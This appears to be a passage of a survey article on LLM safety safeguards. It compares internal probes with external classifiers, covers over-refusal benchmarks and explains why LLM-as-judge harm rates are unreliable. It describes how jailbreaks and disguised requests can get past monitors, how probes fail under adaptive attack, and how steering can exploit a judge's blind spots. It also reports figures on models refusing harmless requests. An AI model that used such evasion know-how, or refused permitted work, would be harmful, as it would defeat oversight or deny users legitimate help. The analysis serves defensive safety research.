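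Making the safeguard visible doesn't seem to have caused many false alarms. By September, frontier model development was one of the three categories where Anthropic reported its lowest false positive rates. Biology was another, even though the company was still deliberately blocking much legitimate research in that field. Anthropic may therefore not count these deliberate blocks as false positives, in which case the reported rates understate how often legitimate work is blocked.

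### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with prompts that resemble harmful ones. Two common collections are XSTest, with 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. Ordinary test questions are too easy to reveal over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models. Two of them, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused less than 1 percent of science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model. A classifier applied to the prompt caused no increase, while one applied to the response raised refusals noticeably.

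Anthropic's figures are much lower. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages, Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent through the API and 0.49 percent on the Claude website, where the model receives a long set of standing instructions. Opus 4.8 refused 0.35 percent through the API and 0.49 percent on the website. These tests ran with Fable's classifiers and model switching turned on. They presumably didn't count a request as refused if Opus answered it after a fallback, so Fable's 0.01 percent refusal rate is compatible with fallbacks in several percent of sessions.

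The measured rate of false alarms also depends on how refusals are counted. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) tested a way of routing requests inside a model for safety, using 913 of OR-Bench's hardest prompts. The original Mistral-7B refused 1.33 percent and the routed version 1.86 percent, a difference of about five prompts. Like the tests of TRACE, this one identified refusals by stock phrases, so it would have missed an answer that opened normally and then withheld the useful part. Fable's invisible safeguard could have produced roughly that kind of answer.

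Weidener and colleagues used a finer scale that distinguishes full help, partial help and refusal. They gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, in sets of three that kept the task the same but changed the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen and then to one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. Three language models judged the responses. The models' outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. This range shows how much a researcher's access depends on the choice of provider, but these aren't false positive rates, because they include the riskiest prompts.

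The judges attributed 99.8 percent of the refusals from Anthropic's models to a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues infer that most came from a small set of standard refusals in Anthropic's service, not from the models' reasoning about each request. A smaller test supports this. Rewording the standing instructions changed the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of three other companies' models by between 27 and 87 points.

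A model's overall refusal rate poorly predicted how well it separated the risk levels. Grok 4.20 separated them best but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's score for separating them was 65 percent lower than its predecessors', with no improvement in detecting the riskiest prompts, which suggests that its additional refusals were mostly of safer prompts. Half of the 18 frontier models in the comparison often hedged on the riskiest prompts but still gave some help. A simple count of refusals would record those responses as either full help or none.

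## Which is more accurate and robust, the internal signal or the external classifier?

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each compared probes with language model classifiers as safeguards for their own commercial models. Both found that a probe performed nearly as well as a language model that used far more compute, and that combining the two gave the best results.

### Anthropic's probe against its classifiers

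Anthropic's first system of this kind used only external classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules for what Claude may and may not say about dangerous weapons. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow high-school chemistry but not the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model turned the rules into training examples, and the researchers used these to fine-tune one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses as they streamed. An early version refused about 44 percent of traffic. A later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

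Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. Paid testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often, but it needed 50 percent more compute. The researchers therefore tried a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. In their example with open models, a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

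Like He and colleagues' probe, this one averages its raw scores over 16 tokens and learns from one label per exchange. To avoid penalising it for low scores on the harmless parts of a harmful exchange, the researchers give each position t a weight that depends on its averaged score z:

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

L = Σ wₜ · error(label, zₜ)

The sums run over all positions in the exchange, and the error is small when a score agrees with the label. Suppose the burglary answer is labeled "harmful", and the probe gives an averaged score of 3 to the 30 tokens about the lock and −4 to the other 180. With equal weights, the loss would be 3.45, almost all of it from the 180 tokens that the probe scored correctly. With the new weights, the 30 tokens about the lock receive 99.5 percent of the total weight, and the loss is only 0.07. Training therefore puts little pressure on the probe to raise its scores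 for the tokens about gaslight and servants' doors.

In a harmless exchange, the same weights increase the penalty for false alarms. If one position out of 210 scores 3 and the rest score −4, the weighting gives that position 84 percent of the weight and raises the loss from 0.03 to 2.56. This suits a streaming safeguard, where a single alarm can end the response. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and combining them lowered it most.

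Cunningham and colleagues tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information about weapons. They set every detector to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. The probe missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks. It did better than a small external classifier and nearly as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times the size of the small one. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, even though all the detectors refused the same share of general conversations.

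The probe also had the advantage of reading the activations of a model larger than Haiku. An earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), found that on prompts about biological weapons, a probe on a large model performed about as well as separate classifiers that used 2 to 9 percent as much compute as that model. Retraining only the large model's last layer performed nearly as well as a separate classifier that used 25 percent as much. A probe on a small model would probably compare less well, because the model would do less computation that the probe could use.

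### False alarms on the same topic

A probe's false alarms on legitimate technical work may come more from its training examples than from the model's hidden states. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five open models to separate harmful requests from everyday ones, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. Each pair had one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The probes caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99 percent of the harmless ones. The same probes raised few false alarms on harmless prompts from XSTest.

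Simple classifiers that counted words and letter sequences also lost accuracy on the pairs, so the problem isn't specific to internal signals. When Schwarz trained probes on labelled pairs instead, they could tell the two items in each pair apart in all three models tested. A developer who wants to avoid flagging legitimate chemistry or security work therefore needs many examples of that work in the training data, with either kind of detector. Anthropic's constitution includes harmless categories for this reason, though the probe still flagged more science than the classifier did.

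Probes pick up more than alarming vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes on four models with classifiers that used only the words in the prompt. On XSTest, the probes scored a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one 88 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best word-based classifier. On OR-Bench, whose prompts come from different authors, the probes did so 67 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the word-based classifier. The probes' advantage therefore shrank on unfamiliar prompts and nearly disappeared for one model.

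### Why the two do better together

A second detector is useful if it catches what the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two detectors that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same harmful inputs:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

How much is gained by combining the internal signal with an external classifier depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. If each detector misses 10 percent of harmful cases and the misses are independent, both miss only 1 percent. They both miss 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5 and 9.1 percent when ρ is 0.9, which makes the second detector almost useless.

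On the attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the two external classifiers' scores were more correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with the Haiku classifier's. They had trained all three on the same kind of data. The external classifiers each process the text themselves, while the probe uses Sonnet's internal representation of it, which may be why the probe's mistakes differ.

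Their system combines the two scores in a weighted average:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Suppose a system averages the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and flags any exchange that averages above 0. If a harmful exchange scores 2 on the probe and −1 on the classifier, the average is 0.65, so the system flags it. If a harmless question about fermentation scores 1 on the probe and −4 on the classifier, the average is −1.25, and the answer goes through. Averaging changes little if the two detectors make the same mistakes, but when their mistakes differ, the one that is right can often outweigh the one that is wrong.

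The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the two external classifiers together, which require more compute. The weights were chosen using the test data, which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and Haiku classifier.

Averaging the detectors' scores blocks fewer harmless requests than letting any single detector block them. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards in which any one could block a request, and it refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts. They also caution against overinterpreting correlations between safeguards. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two safeguards will tend to fail on the same ones. These differences in difficulty explained 71 percent of the association between pairs of their weaker safeguards.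 They are less of a problem for Anthropic's result, because all three detectors scored the same exchanges, so the differences would tend to raise every correlation.

### The production system and its refusal rates

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks it. This is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and one that needs more examines the suspicious cases.

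Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent, so the second-stage classifier cleared about 99 percent of what the probe escalated. The probe can therefore escalate many harmless exchanges without disrupting users. But if it scores a harmful exchange below the escalation threshold, the classifier never checks it.

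The table compares the four systems the researchers tested. A "serious weakness" is an attack that, on more than five of eight test questions, got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
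| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Sending only 5.5 percent of traffic to that same classifier would reduce computation by at most about 18 times. Much of the remaining reduction came from a newer classifier that needs about a third as much computation to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

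The evidence for better robustness is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. The 5.1 in the table comes from one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Assuming that attempts are independent, testers would find at most one such weakness about 48 percent of the time if the final system were no more robust than the exchange classifier, and about 12 percent of the time if it were no more robust than the oldest system.

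Another reported refusal rate for the older pair of classifiers is 0.38 percent, about five times the 0.073 percent in the table, but the two figures describe different versions of the system. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38 percent with classifiers that covered chemical weapons. It is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, or about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations. The 0.073 percent comes from a version that Cunningham and colleagues built later, with broader rules and a threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. The earlier thresholds allowed many more false alarms, including up to 5 percent on individual WildChat prompts, which probably explains most of the gap.

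The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. Compared with 0.073 percent, the drop is about a third. Two of the systems in the table refused less than the final one. The announcement also describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts everything the system flagged, including harmful queries.

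### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

In Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same requests. One of these was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, so part of the study compares a probe with the same model's stated verdict. Unlike Anthropic's classifiers, the instructed models had no special training for the task, so they are easier to match.

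The table shows the main results. The last column is a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probes were trained only on short inputs, except in the last row.

| Detector | False alarms, short inputs | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
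| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, instructed | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
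| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |

The two ordinary probes nearly matched the instructed models on short attacks but missed almost all attacks in long inputs, where a short request sits beside a huge amount of code. They missed these because they average scores across all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 with 20 other tokens, but with 900,000 it is almost exactly −1, which is what the input would score without the request.

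An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more heavily than others, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. Even if each harmful token had a thousand times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 harmful tokens would have only about 2 percent of the total weight in the long input.

The MultiMax probe takes a maximum instead of an average:

score = Σ over heads of ( highest value that the head gives to any token )

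The probe learns several small scoring rules called heads, usually ten in this study. Harmless tokens can't dilute the highest value, however long the input is. The probe missed only 0.4 percent of long attacks, but a stray high value can occur at any of a million tokens, and the probe flagged 7.8 percent of long harmless inputs.

The rolling-window probe avoids most of these false alarms. It takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. This reduces the effect of a stray token, while a harmful request can still fill a whole window. Anthropic's 16-token average serves much the same purpose. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but was 22 times as expensive.

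Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for further tests. They describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. That description seems fair given the wide margins of error, but their results don't support their claim that one probe outperformed all the language models. That probe's weighted error was 2.50 percent, higher than Flash's 2.04 percent and Pro's 2.21 percent.

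Neither the internal signal nor the external classifier was consistently better on disguised requests. The rolling-window probe missed 2.4 percent of a set of known jailbreaks, while the instructed Flash model missed 8.7 percent. On newly generated jailbreaks, the probe missed 42.5 percent and Flash missed 20.7 percent.

Google's cascade passes a request if the probe's score is below one threshold, flags it if the score is above a second, higher threshold, and sends anything in between to Flash. The best setting sent about 8 percent of cases to Flash (an appendix gives about 3 percent) and had a lower error rate than either detector alone. A cascade can outperform both of its detectors because one is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw the same effect and attributed it to uncorrelated errors. In Google's study, though, most of the differences between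 settings were within the margin of error.

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can let an exchange through on its own, but only the combined score can block one. Google's probe can also flag a request without a further check when its score is high enough.

The Gemini probes monitored only inputs, so they couldn't detect the sentence about the lock in the burglary answer.

### Does a deceived model misjudge its own answer?

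Internal signals could plausibly fail on disguised requests, which is when an operator most needs them. If a disguise leads a model to treat burglary instructions as local history, its hidden states may represent the answer as history. A probe reading those states could then miss the harm for the same reason the model complied. A separate classifier might not make the same mistake.

Anthropic argues in its announcement that an attacker can manipulate Claude's output but that it is "much harder to manipulate its internal representations". The announcement doesn't cite an experiment that tests this directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had earlier warned that probes might be less robust under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that monitors of hidden states can "in many cases" be harder to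 bypass than text filters, and recommends using both.

Early studies of hidden states gave some support to each side. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the internal harm signal in most of the models tested. The drop was large in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B, and its size wasn't clearly related to how well a jailbreak worked. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that some jailbreak prompts looked safe throughout Llama 2's layers, while others still looked harmful in the last ones. A probe therefore has a good chance of catching jailbreaks that succeed even though the model represents them as harmful, but not those that it represents as safe.

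*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) offers a more direct test by separating harmful requests that a model refused from those it answered. Only the answered ones need a second safeguard. The study set each monitor to flag 1 percent of harmless requests. On one set of 647 requests, a version of Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from harm clusters, caught 66 percent of the refused requests but 24 percent of the answered ones. Two other probes had a wider gap, catching refused requests 3.2 times as often as answered ones.

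A gap like this can make a monitor look much more useful than it is. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers 20. At Latent Guard's rates, the monitor would catch about 53 of the refused requests and 5 of the answered ones. That is 58 percent of all the harmful requests, but the monitor would miss 15 of the 20 that the model answered.

These results support the argument about shared failure, but external classifiers had the same weakness. One guard model in the study caught 55 percent of refused requests and 26 percent of answered ones. The internal signals in both the generator and the guard were weaker when a request was worded more mildly. Using a separate model therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgement, although the gap between refused and answered requests was wider for the internal monitors than for any text guard except Llama Guard 3.

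The experiment also tested requests, but the argument is about how the model judges its own answer. The TrajGuard results suggest that a model can misjudge a disguised question and still produce hidden states that indicate its answer is harmful. Internal monitors should therefore check responses as well as prompts.

Simple probes can be much weaker than guard models against attacks designed to evade them. On Vicuna-7B, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a guard model cut the success of attacks aimed at it from 74 to 3 percent, while a linear probe on one middle layer left success at 73 percent. The same probe had blocked 89 percent of plain harmful prompts, so accuracy on ordinary harmful prompts is poor evidence of robustness. The result may not apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer of a much larger model and has far more training data. Attackers who adapt to a safeguard can still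 defeat both probes and guard models.

### Access, upkeep and use

Companies that access a model through an API usually have to rely on external classifiers, because they can't read its hidden states. For the company hosting the model, a probe is cheaper to run and easier to use with streaming. It can score each token as the model generates it, whereas a separate classifier has to process the token afterwards.

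A probe also needs to be rechecked whenever the model changes. Anthropic's main experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the production version runs on Sonnet 4.5. Some probes transfer between closely related models, but their thresholds may not. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts on the original models. The same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent on distilled versions of those models, which had been trained on another model's outputs.

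Changing the safety policy takes similar work for internal probes and external classifiers. With Anthropic's method, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains. Sharma and colleagues note that the same examples can train either a classifier or a probe, though a probe has far fewer weights to train. *LLM Safety From Within* reports that its detector, which reads several internal layers, outperformed open guard models while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

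Anthropic's and Google's systems both use internal signals to decide what to block, not to change what the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding classifier signals into the sampling process as future work, so their production figures don't show how well the same probe would steer a response. In the cascade, a second classifier dismisses about 99 percent of the probe's alarms. If the probe's score changed token probabilities directly, those false alarms could alter harmless answers before anything could correct them.

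## How can harmlessness be measured when the judge may be wrong?

Nearly every rate of harmful output in the preceding sections depends on another model's judgment. In their paper on RAIN, Li and colleagues say they relied on GPT-4 because "there is no ground truth for the harmlessness of model responses." They also used GPT-4 as the standard for measuring how accurately each model judged its own text, so its errors would distort those figures too.

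### Who supplied the labels and who judged the results

Steering studies need harm judgments both to train or guide the method and to score its output. The table shows where seven of the studies described earlier got these judgments.

| Study | Source of the labels or scores | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, RAIN | the generator's own verdict | GPT-4, plus ten people for one model |
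| Zhang and colleagues, reset token | human preferences, filtered by Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 2 |
| *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Garg and colleagues, TRACE | Kimi-K2 | HarmBench classifier, plus a phrase list for refusals |
| Khanov and colleagues, ARGS | a reward model trained on human preferences | the same reward model, plus GPT-4 |
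| Saglam and Kalogerias | OpenAI's Moderation API | OpenAI's Moderation API |
| Sel and colleagues, BSAFE | Gemma 2 27B, which wrote the harmful examples | Gemini 2.0 |

In the reset-token study, filtering with Llama Guard 2 removed about 90 percent of the original safety data. The comparison model was trained on the same filtered pairs, so some of Llama Guard's errors probably affect both models equally. But only the reset model was trained on the points where Llama Guard's verdict changed to "unsafe", which may give it an advantage when Llama Guard is the judge.

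The evaluation of value-filtered decoding is even more circular. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the labeller, the judge, and one of the three steered models, so it graded its own answers in the tests where it was steered. The competing methods all used the same value estimates, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any one gain.

TRACE took S-Eval prompts whose stored responses Kimi-K2 had labelled harmful and had Qwen3-8B answer them again without steering. A different judge, the HarmBench classifier, labelled only 63.4 percent of the new answers harmful. Some of the new answers may have been safer than the stored ones, but part of the gap probably comes from the judges' different standards.

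### How a method can learn the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers about burglary, and 100 are harmful. Of these, 60 give plain instructions and 40 present the instructions as history. If the judge flags only the 60 plain ones, the measured harm rate is 6 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

Training a method on this judge's labels teaches it to avoid plain instructions but not historical ones. Suppose it turns 40 of the 60 plain answers into harmless ones and the other 20 into historical ones. The harm rate measured by the judge falls to zero, while the true rate falls only from 10 to 6 percent. A method can also improve its score by never mentioning crowbars if the judge wrongly flags harmless answers that mention them.

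A different judge could expose both problems if it doesn't make the same mistakes. The risk is greatest when a system searches for text that passes the judge, as Saglam and Kalogerias' system does with the Moderation API.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found a similar effect in attacks on models. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. It appeared to be the most successful attack in one comparison, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

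If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, an attacker who gets 100 harmless responses has a 63 percent chance of having at least one counted as a success. Attacks that select for high harm scores therefore pick up the judge's false alarms. Steering that selects for low scores would likewise pick up harmful text that the judge misses.

### What the judge reads and counts

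Garg and colleagues let each model write up to 2,048 tokens, but cut every answer to 512 tokens before the HarmBench classifier judged it. At thirty tokens a sentence, that leaves about 17 sentences. The whole burglary answer fits within that limit, but if the sentence about the lock came twentieth, it would be cut and the answer would count as a failed attack.

The same limit applied before and after steering, so it matters most if steering delays the harm, which is a real possibility. In the researchers' analysis, refusal and redirection patterns appeared from the first quarter of the steered answers onward, but patterns linked to simulated cyberattacks remained common.

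The refusal count is also crude because it is based on eleven stock phrases. It would include a history lesson that quotes a constable saying "I cannot find the key" but not a reply of "That isn't something I'll help with."

Small changes in this count can also be misleading when most answers are already refusals. On S-Eval, steering raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to prompts in the safe group that counted as refusals from 84.8 to 85.6 percent. This 0.8-point increase equals about 5 percent of the answers that hadn't been refusals. For Qwen3-8B on WildGuard prompts, where far fewer answers were refusals before steering, the corresponding share was under 1 percent.

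### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the rate it reports. They need its specificity and its recall, which statisticians call sensitivity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways a flag can arise:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

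Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language model judges.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 10 percent of responses before steering and 6 percent after. The corrected rates are

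before: (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 5.9%

after: (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85 ≈ 1.2%

Steering appears to have removed 40 percent of the harm based on the raw figures, but 80 percent based on the corrected figures. The judge flags 5 percent of harmless responses regardless of how good the method is, and after steering these false alarms make up about 82 percent of all flags.

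Llama Guard 2 flagged 1.5 percent of answers from the Llama model with resets. The formula implies that, chance aside, it passed at least 98.5 percent of the harmless ones. But it may still have missed harmful answers. If it caught only half of them and raised no false alarms, the true rate of harmful answers would be 3 percent.

To apply the correction, researchers have to estimate both error rates from responses that people have labelled, and small errors in these estimates matter when harm is rare. In the example, the corrected rate after steering would be zero if specificity were 94 percent instead of 95, and 2.3 percent if it were 96. Even with 1,000 labelled harmless responses, the margin of error on specificity would be about 1.4 points, wide enough to include both values.

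The correction is least useful when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a reported rate of zero can't be used to bound the true rate without independent human labels. The paper examined a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions, and the judge recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. The paper roughly calculates that if this kind of judge reports one defect in ten cases, the true rate could be 29 to 56 percent. The same caution applies to the zeros in Saglam and Kalogerias' results.

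### When steering changes the error rates

The correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates before and after steering, but steering changes the text and can easily change those rates. Suppose steering leaves the share of harmful responses at 5.9 percent, but adds stock cautions to harmless answers and removes words such as "crowbar" from them. The judge then recognises harmless answers more easily, and its specificity rises from 95 to 99 percent.

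The observed rate then falls from 10 to 6.2 percent. If the researchers still assume a specificity of 95 percent, the corrected rate falls from 5.9 to 1.5 percent. The earlier example, where the improvement was real, gave almost the same result.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used exam questions with known answers to demonstrate the problem. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, Gemma fell 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

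The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures its quality with the bottom half of the correction formula:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Because the correction divides by J, a small J greatly magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

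A safer method uses separate human labels for each model. PPI++, which performed best in Fiedler's tests, starts from those labels and adjusts them with the judge's verdicts:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on other responses − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people find that 5 percent of a sample of steered responses are harmful. The judge flags 8 percent of the same sample and 9 percent of a much larger set. With the weight λ at 0.5, the estimate is 5 + 0.5 × (9 − 8), or 5.5 percent. When the judge is poor, the method sets λ near zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

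In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. Separate labels therefore help, but they don't fully correct for a very weak judge. A steering study that used this method would need people to label one sample of steered responses and another of unsteered ones.

### How much judges' error rates vary

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether a change of style alone can change a judge's errors. They took 100 responses, half of which a majority of three people had labeled harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in different styles. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels at least 99 percent of the time. In a separate test, they left the responses unchanged but placed harmless answers before and after them.

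| Judge | Harmless flagged, original | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, told as a story | Harmful missed, harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

With only 50 harmful responses, a single response changes the detection rate by 2 points, but many of these differences are far larger. The TRACE experiments use the HarmBench classifier as the judge. If steering made every answer read more like a story but left it just as harmful, this judge's detection rate could fall from 88 to 64 percent, and the method would appear to stop about a quarter of attacks.

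WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, but it labeled every harmful response as safe when harmless text was added on both sides. Its J was then zero, so the correction formula would divide by zero. The burglary answer is similar, with one harmful sentence in the middle of a harmless lesson. The HarmBench classifier withstood the text on both sides, but when Eiras and colleagues added much longer harmless text after the response, the share of harmful responses it missed rose from 12 to 94 percent.

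Schwinn and colleagues tested judges on a larger scale, using responses that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. They collected 6,642 human labels, about a third of them their own and the rest from paid labellers. People considered only 1,437 of the responses harmful, or 22 percent, even though an automatic judge called StrongREJECT had flagged every one. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its description of the scores fits the counts.)

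Four other judges averaged between 53 and 57 percent accuracy on a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time. Changing the threshold didn't help much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, one judge's score for ranking harmful text above harmless text ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), depending on the attack.

This result is alarming, but people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. A judge can do little better than a coin flip on flagged responses and still be accurate overall. If 95 of 100 answers are plain refusals and a judge is right on 55 percent of the other five, its overall accuracy is about 98 percent. However, those five answers largely determine the reported attack success rate. Answers like these are also likely to make up a larger share of the remaining flags once steering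 has removed the obvious harm.

A judge's instructions affect its verdicts too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) compares twelve sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each set to judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across the twelve sets. Simple rewording caused most of the variation. Instructions that described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave higher rates than those that described it as a "senior AI safety evaluator".

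That range is several times larger than many of the gains in steering studies. It is less worrying because copyright requests, a quarter of the total, varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The models' ranking also stayed fairly stable, with changes mainly among models with similar rates. Comparing a method before and after steering under one set of instructions is therefore safer than comparing harm rates from two papers. The experiment had no human labels, so we can't tell which wording was most accurate.

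### People, rubrics and outcomes that can be checked

The most direct way to check an automatic judge is to compare its ratings with those of human judges. In the RAIN study, ten people who were not authors rated shuffled answers from LLaMA-2 13B with and without the method. The researchers asked them not to use GPT that week. They rated 89.5 percent of the ordinary answers and 96.6 percent of the RAIN answers harmless. GPT-4 rated 91.1 and 98.3 percent harmless, respectively.

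The improvement was almost identical under both judges, at 7.1 and 7.2 points. This is good evidence that RAIN's gain on this model wasn't an artefact of using GPT-4. But people found twice as much remaining harm as GPT-4 did, 3.4 percent against 1.7 percent. Similar totals also don't show that the panel and GPT-4 objected to the same answers. All ten people had degrees, in fields such as computer science and economics, but those degrees wouldn't necessarily help them recognise working instructions for opening a lock.

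Human panels also need many labels to measure small changes. With 300 steered and 300 unsteered responses, a measured fall from 10 to 6 percent would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points, more than the fall itself. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about 2.4 points. This would take 2,000 labels for one method on one model, less than a third of the number Schwinn and colleagues collected.

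Human labellers also need a definition of harm. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Zhang counted an answer as harmful only if it gave specific information that someone could use. A confident but useless guide to opening a lock would therefore be harmful in the first study and harmless in the second, even if neither the panel nor the judge made a mistake.

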